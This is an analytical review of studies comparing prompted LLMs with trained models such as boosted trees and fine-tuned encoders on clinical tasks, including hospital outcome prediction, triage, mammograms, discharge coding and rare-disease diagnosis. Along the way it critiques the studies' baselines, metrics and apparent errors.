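Sakai and Lam conclude in favor of LLMs, but this does not settle the question because they count fine-tuned encoders as LLMs. They compare this combined group with older methods, such as simple statistical models that use word counts. Encoders could still outperform prompted LLMs even if both outperform the older methods.

The selection of studies also skews the result. The review included only papers that used at least one pretrained language model, and researchers who try a new method tend to publish when it works. For each paper, Sakai and Lam classified only the best-performing model by type. Their review also covers far more than diagnosis, including tweets about vaccines, patients' reviews of doctors and abstracts of research papers. The search ended in September 2024, before the release of the LLMs that performed best on notes in *ClinicRealm*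 and in the stroke registry.

Among the review's studies in which a text could have several labels at once, as with discharge codes, BERT-type encoders were the best model about half the time, and commercial LLMs such as GPT-4 were best least often. Commercial LLMs were the most common choice where the answer was yes or no, or exactly one category. *CliniBench* and *ClinicRealm* divide in the same way. The pattern partly reflects what researchers chose to try, since few would have sent a hospital's notes to a commercial service in 2022 to assign a thousand codes.

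## Which does better on measurements, coded records and images?

Trained models usually beat prompted LLMs on tables of measurements, and the gap looks larger on medical images. On tables, the gap was huge with the LLMs of 2023 and has probably narrowed since, but it is hard to say by how much because several of the most quotable results come from experiments with weak baselines or apparent mistakes.

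### Turning a table into a prompt

An LLM takes text, so researchers first have to write the table out as text. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, used JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each column name with its value. Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, turned the values into sentences. *ClinicRealm* listed each measurement with its unit and its normal range, which the researchers looked up by hand. Three days of a patient's pulse might be listed as "heart rate (beats per minute, normal 60–100): 88, 104, 121".

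An LLM can infer from a line like this that the pulse is too fast and rising, as any doctor would. Gradient-boosted trees start with no medical knowledge, but they learn from thousands of labelled rows the value at which risk starts to climb in these particular patients, how much more a fast pulse matters when blood pressure is low, and how common the outcome is. The prompt contains none of that information, so the LLM has to weigh a dozen or more abnormal values using general medical knowledge alone.

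Tree-based models and LLMs handle missing values differently. Brown and colleagues replaced missing numbers with −1 because they assumed that a clinician typing into a chatbot would not estimate them statistically. Tree-based models can learn that patients with −1 for some test had better outcomes than the rest, perhaps because doctors order that test only when they are worried. An LLM given a blood pressure of −1 has to infer that nobody measured it.

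Some columns mean almost nothing outside one hospital. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Brown and colleagues predicted discharge partly from the audit log, which records what staff do in a patient's electronic file. Staff activity evidently changes before a patient goes home, and tree models can learn that pattern, but no textbook describes it. The researchers also chose the 15 audit-log columns that most helped a boosted-tree model, which biases the comparison towards trees.

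### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against boosted trees

Brown and colleagues tested two predictions: whether a Vanderbilt inpatient would go home within 24 hours (28,880 records), and whether an emergency patient in MIMIC-IV would move to intensive care within 24 hours (393,576 records). They trained boosted trees with default settings and sent 1,500 random cases from each dataset to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a second run, they added five similar patients and their outcomes to the prompt. AUROC is on a scale of 0 to 100 here and below.

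| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 84.7 | 0.134 | 89.4 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 | 0.251 | 60.2 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five similar patients | 63.8 | 0.246 | 61.0 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7 | 0.384 | 51.7 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with five similar patients | 51.2 | 0.477 | 60.8 | 0.078 |

The tree-based models lead by more than 20 points in every comparison, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of columns or the smaller LLM sample. *ClinicalBench* (2024) similarly found that none of its 22 LLMs beat the traditional models on three hospital prediction tasks.

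The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and what happened, with $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every patient a 50% probability would score exactly 0.25, so GPT-4's probabilities for discharge were no more useful than that. For transfer to intensive care, GPT-3.5 ranked patients almost at random yet scored 0.060, which is possible only if transfers were rare (roughly 6% of patients or fewer) and the model gave nearly everyone a low probability. GPT-4 ranked patients somewhat better but scored 0.219, so it must have given high probabilities to many patients who never went to intensive care.

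The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell patients apart, so Brown and colleagues also plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies. The trees' curve lay almost on the diagonal, where the two agree, while the curves for both GPT models were far from it.

Zero-shot GPT-4 was fairer than the trees in all 12 comparisons across the two datasets. Brown and colleagues compared error rates, and the share of positive answers, between groups defined by race, sex and age. This is only a weak point in GPT-4's favor, because random guessing would also treat every group alike, and they doubt that the added fairness could justify using such a poor predictor.

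The privacy result is less clear than the paper suggests. A hospital that sends data to an outside company may want to blur personal details first, so Brown and colleagues grouped age, race and similar columns more and more coarsely, then removed them. The trees' AUROC changed by at most 0.3 points, perhaps because other columns carry the same information. GPT-4's changed by up to 3 points in no consistent direction, and mild blurring raised it. The paper concludes that LLMs are more sensitive to lost detail, but its significance tests treat 30 resamples of the same patients as independent evidence, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Only one drop for GPT-4 seems worth following up: with five similar patients in the prompt, its AUROC on intensive care fell from 61 to 53 when the personal details were removed.

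### Newer LLMs on hospital measurements

*ClinicRealm* made a similar comparison with later models on MIMIC-IV. Each patient had up to 17 measurements a day, such as vital signs, and the test set was again 200 patients. GPT-5's scores come from the published version and the others from the preprint.

| Model | How it got the task | Death in hospital | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCare (neural network for patient records) | Trained on 8,750 patients | 94.3 | 82.3 |
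| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | Trained on 8,750 patients | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | Trained on 8,750 patients | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Trained on 8,750 patients | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt with solved examples | 86.0 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompt with solved examples | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 81.3 | 65.7 |

GPT-4o scored at least 15 points higher than fully trained boosted trees at predicting death. This gap may not be reliable, and the trees' results are the first thing to check.

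The tree models' scores in *ClinicRealm* are suspiciously low. In the same study, XGBoost reached 98.1 at predicting death among COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China, ahead of GPT-4o's best score of 96.8. In *ClinicalBench*, XGBoost reached 98.3 at predicting death in MIMIC-IV. The patients there were different (about 3.5% died, against 8.5% in *ClinicRealm*'s test set), so the scores should not be expected to match, but a gap of 34 points suggests a problem with the trees' input. Trees need one row per patient, and reducing a week of measurements to a single row can easily lose the trend, whereas AdaCare and the LSTM process the days in order.

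The neural networks are therefore the fairer comparison, and they beat every LLM on both tasks. The death scores overstate how well all the models predict, because the table covers the whole stay and so includes vital signs from the last day of life for patients who died. Readmission is a real prediction, and on that task the LSTM leads DeepSeek-R1, the best LLM, by about 9 points. Each score has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The LLMs compare better with models that had very little training data, such as AdaCare trained on ten patients, which scored 80.0 for death.

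GPT-5 predicted death and readmission much better from discharge summaries (97.6 and 86.3) than from tables of measurements. Adding the table to the summary lowered its scores to 92.0 and 73.8. The clinicians who reviewed the LLMs' explanations also found that the models sometimes misread or invented details when given dense columns of numbers.

### Coded records

Hospital records also hold codes for conditions, medicines and procedures. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used such data to predict which patients discharged from an emergency department would return and be admitted within nine days. An LLM first used the notes and codes to summarize how ill each patient was, then estimated the risk.

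At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash with solved examples reached an AUROC of 74.6, against 72.3 for boosted trees. The trees had only the structured data, so Gemini's small lead may come from its access to the notes. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini reached 78.9 and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the columns, converted to a probability) reached 79.9, but the sample had 106 return admissions, too few to show which model was better. The two hospitals also used different LLMs, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

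Of 231 return admissions in their shared test set at Cornell, Gemini caught 30 that the trees missed, and the trees caught 38 that Gemini missed, so combining them might work better than using either alone. The traditional models needed far less computing, though. They trained and ran in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, while Gemini with solved examples used about 17,600 tokens per visit.

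An LLM can also turn coded records into vectors, once software has replaced each code with its description. A small classifier then learns from those vectors. *LLM embeddings match EHR foundation models*, a HealthManagement.org summary of work by Hegselmann and colleagues, reports that this method matched a specialized health-record model on familiar data. The method did slightly better on an outside group of patients, whose codes the specialized model only partly covered, but it needed far more computing power. Because the method involves training a classifier, its results are not evidence that prompting an LLM works.

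### A near tie on Parkinson disease

Shin and colleagues tested LLMs on an actual diagnostic task, using data from 1,063 patients and 297 healthy volunteers in a Parkinson disease research program. On 122 test participants, the best few-shot LLMs had a macro-F1 of 98.7, compared with 96.0 for logistic regression. On 31 people who joined the program later, the best LLMs scored 96.8 and logistic regression scored 90.3.

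These leads are tiny, at about two patients each. An accuracy of 97.5% on 122 people means three mistakes, and 99.2% means one. Among the 31 later participants, the difference was again about three mistakes to one. Shin and colleagues also tried several LLMs and prompt formats, so the best scores are probably partly due to luck. They present the study as exploratory and do not claim that LLMs are superior.

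The task was also easy. The researchers left out people with early signs of the disease and people whose brain scans did not fit the diagnosis, who are the hard cases in a clinic. The LLMs worked from ten columns that a trained model had ranked as the most informative. So the LLMs can evidently use a short list of familiar clinical findings, but neither the Vanderbilt audit log nor a week of raw measurements comes in that form.

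### Does the LLM make safer mistakes?

*Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model for pediatric emergency triage* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared XGBoost with a fine-tuned LLM on a different kind of label, the triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that nurses assign to each child at a children's emergency department in Korea. The researchers trained both models on past visits and tested them on 14,832 others. The LLM, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), received the nurse's free-text note as well as the structured data, while XGBoost received only the structured data.

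| Measure | XGBoost | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 61.8 | 41.7 |
| Recall, level 1 | 52.2% | 38.2% |
| Recall, level 2 | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Recall, level 5 | 56.7% | 3.7% |
| Level 2 children placed at level 4 or 5 | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Children placed at too urgent a level | 14.5% | 26.6% |

XGBoost was clearly more accurate, even without the notes. But the LLM less often placed a level 1 or 2 child at level 4 or 5, the error that Lee and colleagues consider most dangerous. It did so 97 times, compared with 143 for XGBoost. The difference came entirely from level 2 children, since each model made this error with four of the 251 level 1 children.

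That advantage is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A useless program that put every child at level 3 would never make this error, and the LLM had a similar tendency. It identified only 38% of the level 1 children and placed most of the others at level 2 or 3, errors that the measure does not count. It also placed 1,785 more children at too urgent a level than XGBoost did, or about 39 for each dangerous error avoided.

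The training goal may matter more here than the type of model. Lee and colleagues trained the LLM with a reward that penalized under-triage (placing a child at too low a level of urgency) more heavily than over-triage. XGBoost was trained with extra weight on rare urgency levels but no such penalty. Its developers could also shift its thresholds towards caution, and a fair test would compare the two models at the same rate of over-triage.

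### A gap of 57 points

*LLM is Not All You Need* (Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay, 2026) reports the largest gap. On a diabetes dataset with eight columns, LightGBM was right 99.8% of the time and zero-shot Gemini 2.5 Flash 42.2%. A second dataset contained survey answers labelled with a type of depression. The last row of the table below shows the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. For diabetes, that figure assumes that about 35% of patients have the disease, as in a well-known dataset with the same eight columns.

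| Model | Diabetes, accuracy | Depression type, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Logistic regression | 77.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 42.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 66.6% | 1.5% |
| Most common answer for everyone | about 65% | 31% |

LightGBM's diabetes score is probably inflated. The well-known diabetes dataset has 768 patients, but the table used here has 2,768 rows. If the larger table repeats patients, many test rows also appear in the training data, where trees can memorize them. Logistic regression can't memorize individual rows, which would explain why it reached only 77%. Raval and colleagues mention possible leakage, and counting identical rows would show whether the table repeats patients.

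Accuracy can easily fall below 50% on an unbalanced set, and Gemini's 42% is close to chance for the number of patients it flagged. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly flagged 135 patients and made 320 mistakes. Since 35% of the 554 patients were diabetic, it must have flagged about 400 in total. Flagging that many at random would give an accuracy of about 43%.

The model may have flagged so many patients because the prompt listed "Glucose" without a unit or the type of test. In the well-known dataset, this column is blood sugar two hours after a sugary drink. A value of 130 is normal on that test but would indicate diabetes on a fasting test.

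The AUROC of 49 is harder to excuse. Higher glucose was associated with diabetes in these data, so ranking patients by glucose alone should beat chance, whatever the threshold. An LLM should do at least that well. A mix-up such as matching answers to the wrong patients would produce a score like this. That is only a guess, but a faulty setup is more plausible than a model that cannot connect blood sugar with diabetes.

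Raval and colleagues report an accuracy of 1.5% and a weighted F1 of 0.0004 for Gemma. A model would get exactly those scores if it gave all 400 test cases the same label and that label was correct for six of them, so Gemma had evidently learned to repeat one rare label. The labels were numbers with no description, so medical knowledge was of little use to either LLM. The paper also describes 12 types in one place and 10 in another, while the prompt allows only the digits 0 to 9.

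Gemma had also gone through the training data only once. After ten passes over the diabetes data, its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 83.5%, higher than logistic regression's, although repeated rows could have helped here too. Raval and colleagues show that a brief, cheap round of fine-tuning can fail completely, but their 57-point gap is not a usable estimate of how much better trees are than LLMs.

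### Images

Image classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. The general models compared with them are LLMs that also accept images. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about mammograms from four public collections and compared its scores with published results from specialized models.

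| Collection and question for GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Specialized model on the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED, malignancy | 52.8% | 82.3% |
| InBreast, BI-RADS category (radiologists' scale of suspicion) | 36.9% | 90.6% |
| CMMD, malignancy | 55.0% | 79.7% |
| CBIS-DDSM, malignancy | 58.2% | 82.0% |

Florea and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly, because the specialized models had their own test sets and procedures. GPT-5's questions were balanced, with equal numbers for each answer. A specialized model tested on a natural mix, where most findings are harmless, can reach high accuracy more easily. But if the malignancy question has two possible answers, GPT-5's 53% on a balanced set is close to guessing and too low to be useful for diagnosing cancer, however the test sets differ.

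GPT-5 still did much better than GPT-4o, which scored 42.5% on the same EMBED question. On breast tissue density, accuracy rose from 24% with GPT-4o to 57% with GPT-5. But both models scored about 72% on microscope images of breast tissue, and GPT-4o did better on blood cells, with 80% against 75%. GPT-5 averaged 44% on brain tumor scans, although it was given only three slices through each tumor. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

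Raval and colleagues compared a small neural network trained on 1,687 images with Gemini 2.5 Flash at classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network was 82.8% accurate and Gemini was 58.9% accurate. The F1 scores imply that the network detected about 200 of the malignant lesions in the test set and Gemini fewer than 60. The researchers prompted Gemini to judge, among other things, whether the lesion was wider than 6 millimeters, which can't be measured from a picture without a scale. They had also shrunk the images to 128 by 128 pixels, which makes fine detail hard to see. The trained network had the same small images, but it could learn which visible features went with cancer in this collection.

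On chest images with five possible answers, Gemini was correct on 48.8% and the trained classifier on 48.1%, a difference of one image out of 160. The classifier was a standard network, ResNet-50, and the researchers trained only its final part, on 112 images per category. Both models were wrong more than half the time, so the result shows only that Gemini can match a lightly trained classifier, and a properly trained one would be a much harder test.

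## Which misses more of the rare categories?

Fine-tuned encoders usually miss more of the categories that have few training cases, and often identify none of the cases in them. LLMs do better on these categories if medical texts describe them well, but in most tests they still miss many cases or raise many false alarms. They also do badly on extremely rare diseases.

### Two meanings of "rare"

A category is rare in a dataset if the dataset contains few cases of it, whereas a disease is rare in the population if few people have it. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 50 people in 100,000. The two kinds of rarity often coincide, but either can occur without the other.

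Congenital hypothyroidism is rare, but 305 of the 1,900 children in *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification* (Duque, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) had it, because the researchers had searched for rare diseases. Autism affects roughly one person in a hundred, but only eight of the 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had autism or a related developmental disorder as their main diagnosis. The inpatients' average age was 40, and autism is seldom the main reason for admitting an adult.

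An encoder learns each category from labelled examples, so how well it recognizes a category depends on the number of cases in the dataset. An LLM depends more on how much its training text contained about the disease, and on whether the hospital uses the category the way that text does. An LLM can therefore recognize a disease that appears twice in a hospital's records and miss a code that appears thousands of times.

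### The rarest third of discharge codes

Grundmann and colleagues divided the codes in *CliniBench* into thirds by how many training notes each had. In the hospital-wide ICD-10 data, codes in the rarest third had at most 10 training notes each, and codes in the most common third had more than 67. The cutoffs for ICD-9 were 17 and 126.

Encoders and LLMs both did worse on rarer codes, but the LLMs had higher recall than the encoders in the rarest third. Grundmann and colleagues show these results only in a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

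The overall averages do show that the encoder more than makes up for it elsewhere. Each third contains about the same number of codes, so macro recall is roughly the average of the three:

$$R_{\text{all}} \approx \frac{R_{\text{common}} + R_{\text{middle}} + R_{\text{rare}}}{3}$$

GatorTronS has a macro recall about 3.2 points higher than Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the LLM in the chart, so its leads minus its deficits across the three thirds of the categories must total about 10 points. For example, if the LLM led by 5 points on the rarest third, GatorTronS would have to lead by about 15 points on the other two combined.

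Base rates probably explain much of this pattern. A code with 10 cases among 66,736 training notes applies to about one patient in 6,700. An encoder is trained towards scores that match such frequencies, so a rare code seldom ranks among a patient's top 20 even when the note fits it fairly well. A zero-shot LLM has no information about how often the hospital uses each code, and it can list an unusual disease as readily as a common one. This raises its recall on rare codes but also produces wrong guesses.

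The test set is about 30% as large as the training set, so a code with 10 training notes has about three test cases. Recall for any one of these codes is therefore almost meaningless, but the average over several hundred of them is more reliable.

Tuning a separate threshold for each code counteracts the base rates, because a rare code can then be selected with only a modest score. For GatorTronS, this raised recall in the rarest third of codes and lowered it in the most common third. The table shows the overall effect on the two medical encoders, with the default result first and the tuned result second.

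| Encoder and data | Macro recall | Macro precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS, hospital-wide | 30.5 → 28.6 | 22.7 → 33.4 | 18.5 → 26.0 |
| GatorTronS, intensive care | 28.6 → 20.0 | 24.0 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 25.3 |
| BioMedBERT, hospital-wide | 30.7 → 22.9 | 19.9 → 29.6 | 14.6 → 21.7 |
| BioMedBERT, intensive care | 19.6 → 15.6 | 18.0 → 23.1 | 22.0 → 20.7 |

Macro recall fell in all four rows after tuning, even though tuning is meant to help with rare codes. This is largely because the scoring rule counted only the first 20 codes per patient. The tuned encoders selected an average of 47, so newly selected rare codes pushed common ones off the list. Without that limit, a hospital could keep both, but staff would have many more false alarms to check. Tuning improved macro-F1 only on the hospital-wide data, so it does not reliably fix the problem of rare codes.

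Even LLMs trained on the task do poorly on rare categories. The best of Frick and colleagues' models had an F1 below 10 on codes with fewer than ten training cases.

### Nineteen rare diseases in Madrid

Duque and colleagues published recall for each disease and for both kinds of model, which few studies do. They started with 249,950 notes from pediatric consultations in Madrid about congenital anomalies. A program searched the notes for 20,894 rare disease names from Orphanet, a public database, and used simple rules to flag diseases that a doctor had ruled out or that affected a relative. Four health professionals then checked the full records of patients who seemed to have one of 19 selected diseases. The final dataset has 1,900 patients, 593 of whom had none of the 19 diseases.

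The researchers compared this dictionary program with two encoders pretrained on Spanish medical text, RoBERTa, which accepts up to 512 tokens, and Longformer, which accepts up to 4,096. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small LLM from 2024 trained mainly on English text, with a prompt that listed all 20 possible answers. They trained the encoders on four-fifths of the patients and used them to classify the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that every patient was classified.

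The table gives recall for some of the diseases. The 95% confidence intervals, in brackets, follow from the case counts by Wilson's method.

| Disease | Cases | Longformer | Llama 3, zero-shot | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital hypothyroidism | 305 | 87% (83–91) | 30% (26–36) | 62% (56–67) |
| Prader-Willi syndrome | 37 | 57% (41–71) | 16% (8–31) | 27% (15–43) |
| Marfan syndrome | 32 | 53% (36–69) | 50% (34–66) | 31% (18–49) |
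| Tuberous sclerosis | 30 | 70% (52–83) | 40% (25–58) | 87% (70–95) |
| Cystic fibrosis | 23 | 0% (0–14) | 9% (2–27) | 17% (7–37) |
| Turner syndrome | 22 | 95% (78–99) | 50% (31–69) | 100% (85–100) |
| Angelman syndrome | 17 | 0% (0–18) | 47% (26–69) | 47% (26–69) |
| Distal arthrogryposis | 11 | 0% (0–26) | 18% (5–48) | 55% (28–79) |
| Four diseases with 1 to 3 cases each | 8 | 0% (0–32) | 0% (0–32) | 63% (31–86) |

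Longformer missed every case of seven diseases, each of which had fewer than 25 cases. Llama 3 found at least one case of 15 of the 19 diseases, compared with 12 for Longformer. Duque and colleagues see this as a reason to explore LLMs further, but the count overstates Llama 3's performance. Llama 3 found only 12 of the 51 patients with the three diseases that it could recognize and Longformer could not.

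Llama 3 found about as many patients as Longformer in the rarest diseases and far fewer in the rest. Of the 81 patients with the eight diseases that had fewer than 25 cases each, Llama 3 found 23 and Longformer found 21. All 21 of the patients Longformer found had Turner syndrome. For the seven diseases with 28 to 55 cases, Longformer found 64% of patients and Llama 3 found 33%. For the four most common diseases, Longformer found 85% and Llama 3 found 44%.

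Llama 3's extra coverage also came with many false alarms. It found 11 of the 22 patients with Turner syndrome, but its precision was 7%, which implies about 143 wrong assignments. Longformer found 21 of the 22 and made two wrong assignments, for a precision of 91%.

Duque and colleagues suggest a minimum of 25 cases for a dataset of this kind. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for their data, but Turner syndrome is an exception. Longformer found nearly all of the 22 patients with Turner syndrome but none of the 23 with cystic fibrosis. The dictionary found all 22 and 4 of the 23. Doctors probably name Turner syndrome consistently, so an encoder needs few examples to learn the wording. The notes on cystic fibrosis may use abbreviations or give only indirect evidence. The researchers also counted carriers of some genetic diseases as positive cases, and a carrier's notes can look quite different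 from a patient's.

The dictionary had the best macro scores. Its F1 averaged 65.5 over the 20 categories, compared with 50.9 for Longformer, 49.5 for RoBERTa and 31.3 for zero-shot Llama 3. The paper's figures are somewhat higher (69.3 for the dictionary) because they are calculated from average precision and average recall. Longformer had the highest micro-F1, at 78.7, compared with 67.4 for the dictionary.

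These scores partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. They used the dictionary to select patients, so a child whose notes matched none of its entries was unlikely to be included. This inflates the dictionary's recall. But most of the 593 patients without a listed disease were included because the dictionary had wrongly flagged them, which lowers its precision.

The dictionary missed "Tratalogia de fallot", a misspelling of a heart defect, which the encoders and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 recognized. It also missed congenital hypothyroidism in a note that mentioned only treatment with Eutirox, a thyroid hormone. The encoders made the connection because their training data included enough such patients. But when a note mentioned a previous pregnancy that had ended because of the heart defect, every model wrongly assigned the defect to the child.

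Duque and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 averaged an F1 of 52.9, slightly above Longformer. This lead comes from one patient, the dataset's only case of scleroderma, whom the fine-tuned Llama 3 identified correctly, giving it a perfect F1 for that category. Without scleroderma, Longformer leads by 53.6 to 50.4. The training data can't have included scleroderma when this patient was in the test set, so the LLM must have used the disease's name in the prompt and knowledge from pretraining, which an encoder's final layer cannot do.

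A current LLM would probably do much better than Llama 3 on these notes, because many of the notes name the disease and GPT-5.4 had few problems with abbreviated German entries in the stroke registry. Newer encoders have less room to improve on the smallest categories, because examples are still scarce. An encoder therefore probably needs more cases to overtake an LLM now than this study suggests, but nobody has repeated the study with a recent model.

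Even 55 examples of a category may not be enough. Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, trained classifiers on Spanish descriptions of psychiatric diagnoses, 79,048 of which experts had assigned to one or more of 85 codes. The best model, a fine-tuned encoder, reached a micro-F1 of 86.6, but the study reports no correct predictions for four codes, which had 1, 2, 10 and 55 samples. In Madrid, Longformer found two-thirds of the 55 patients with phenylketonuria (an inherited metabolic disease), so the wording and the overlap between categories evidently matter as well as the number of examples. Ortega and colleagues gave rare codes extra weight during training, but they chose among thousands of configurations by micro-F1, which gives developers little reason to prefer a configuration that finds rare codes.

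### When false alarms outnumber true cases

Sun and colleagues show that an LLM can find every case of a very small category and still be wrong most of the times it assigns that category. They gave the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients from six centers in China to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus, all released before 2025, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Psychiatrists compared the answers with the discharge diagnoses. The table shows GPT-4's results for some diagnostic groups, counting near matches as correct.

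| Group | Patients | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 2,470 | 96% (95–97) | 90% |
| Behavioral disorders that begin in childhood | 635 | 59% (55–63) | 96% |
| Intellectual disability | 177 | 82% (76–87) | 97% |
| Personality disorders | 86 | 72% (62–80) | 55% |
| Eating disorders and similar conditions | 70 | 71% (60–81) | 55% |
| Autism and related disorders | 8 | 100% (68–100) | 31% |

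GPT-4 found all eight patients in the autism group, but its precision was 31%, so about 18 of the roughly 26 patients it assigned to the group did not belong there. Sun and colleagues found that most of these false positives came from the group of childhood behavioral disorders, which includes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Impulsive behavior and social difficulties occur in both groups, and the notes did not always contain the details that distinguish the groups.

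The paper describes this as overdiagnosis, but GPT-4 rarely made the mistake. Precision depends on the share of patients who have the condition ($\pi$), recall ($r$) and the share of other patients whom the model wrongly flags ($f$):

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 8 in 9,923, $r$ is 1 and $f$ is 18 in 9,915, or 0.18%. The model wrongly flags fewer than two in a thousand of the other patients, but the category is so small that it still produces more false alarms (18) than true cases (8). A psychiatrist who reviewed the flagged records would find all eight patients by reading only 26 records. The result would be much worse if the hospital entered the label automatically, because 18 of the 26 labels would be wrong.

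The confidence interval for GPT-4's recall goes down to 68%, so eight patients are too few to show that it would rarely miss such a case. GPT-3.5 found seven of the eight and wrongly flagged about 37 others. The results for GLM-4-Plus are inconsistent, because one table gives a recall of 50% and another shows six of the eight diagnoses as correct.

GPT-4 had its lowest recall on childhood behavioral disorders, a group with 635 patients, so recall did not simply fall as groups got smaller. A model that needs no training cases has no particular reason to do worse on smaller groups, but Sun and colleagues did not train a classifier for comparison.

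The published macro-F1 scores make the LLMs look worse on small groups than they were. The paper gives 65.5 for GPT-4 and 71.2 for GLM-4-Plus, but the ten F1 scores in its own table average 78.6 and 78.3. Including extra categories with an F1 of zero, two for GPT-4 and one for GLM-4-Plus, would produce the lower figures. These categories were probably labels that the models produced but no patient had. GLM-4-Plus's lead on macro-F1 disappears when the average covers only the ten real groups.

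### Common codes that LLMs miss

LLMs can also miss categories that are common in the data. *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) tested 11 LLMs on 1,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, 150 for each of ten frequent codes. The models had to name the main diagnosis and list the others. Three codes had F1 scores at or near zero for the main diagnosis, even when only the first three characters of the code had to match.

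| Code | Stays with the code | Stays with it as main diagnosis | Best F1, main diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I13, hypertensive heart and kidney disease | 8,366 | 2,114 | 2% |
| Z51, other medical care | 6,919 | 2,370 | 0% |
| Y92, place where an injury or other event occurred | 35,297 | 0 | 5% |

The result for Y92 is weak evidence of how well a model recognizes that code, because Y92 is never the main diagnosis in these data. The published score for each code probably covers the main diagnoses of the 150 summaries for that code, whatever they were, rather than the code itself. Z79 (long-term drug therapy) is never the main diagnosis either, yet DeepSeek Reasoner scored 20% on it, and F1 cannot be above zero for a code with no true cases.

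The failures on I13 and Z51 are more likely to be real, since each was the main diagnosis in more than 2,000 stays. Choosing either code depends on coding rules. I13 combines high blood pressure, heart disease and kidney disease in one code, where a doctor might write "heart failure". Z51 covers stays whose purpose is a treatment such as chemotherapy, and coders list the treatment first and the cancer second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, had an F1 of 43% on the full list of diagnoses for the I13 summaries, slightly above its average for all ten codes. So it could evidently extract diagnoses from these summaries but chose the wrong one as the main diagnosis.

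The LLMs also received degraded input, because a program had reduced each summary to a list of medical terms, with counts and a note of whether each was affirmed or denied. This removed the order of events and most of the context. Sepsis is a well-known condition, yet no model scored above 15% on the main diagnosis for the sepsis summaries, so the input or the scoring probably explains much of the low results. Mustafa and colleagues did not train a classifier, but one trained on thousands of examples of the codes I13 and Z51 would have a good chance of learning how the hospital uses them.

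### Diseases that few people have

An LLM may have learned a lot about a disease that is rare in the population if medical texts describe it well. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the models on 121 diseases from China's national catalogue of rare diseases. GPT-4o received a description of each disease's symptoms and gave one main diagnosis and five alternatives. The correct disease was among the six for 109 of the 121 (90%) and was the main diagnosis for 94 (78%). Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters also reached 90% in English, while Qwen2.5 with 7 billion reached 48%.

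This tests textbook knowledge more than diagnosis. The descriptions came from a registry and summarized each disease, whereas a real patient has only some of the symptoms and perhaps a few unrelated ones. The judges also accepted a broader category as correct. The catalogue includes only diseases with established methods of diagnosis and treatment, so it leaves out the most obscure ones.

LLMs do much worse on individual cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies with 39,529 cases. The LLM's first suggestion was correct in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 35% to 52%). The results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to any particular use. The table shows how LLMs did on four collections of cases without extra tools or training. Nguyen and colleagues call a disease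 ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in a million.

| Collection | Ultra-rare share of diseases | Cases per disease | First suggestion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 2% | 2.3 | 65% |
| RareBench | 29% | 3.7 | 15–46% |
| MAC Medline | 30% | 1.0 | 16–20% |
| Phenopacket Store | 53% | 7.2–8.5 | 15–24% |

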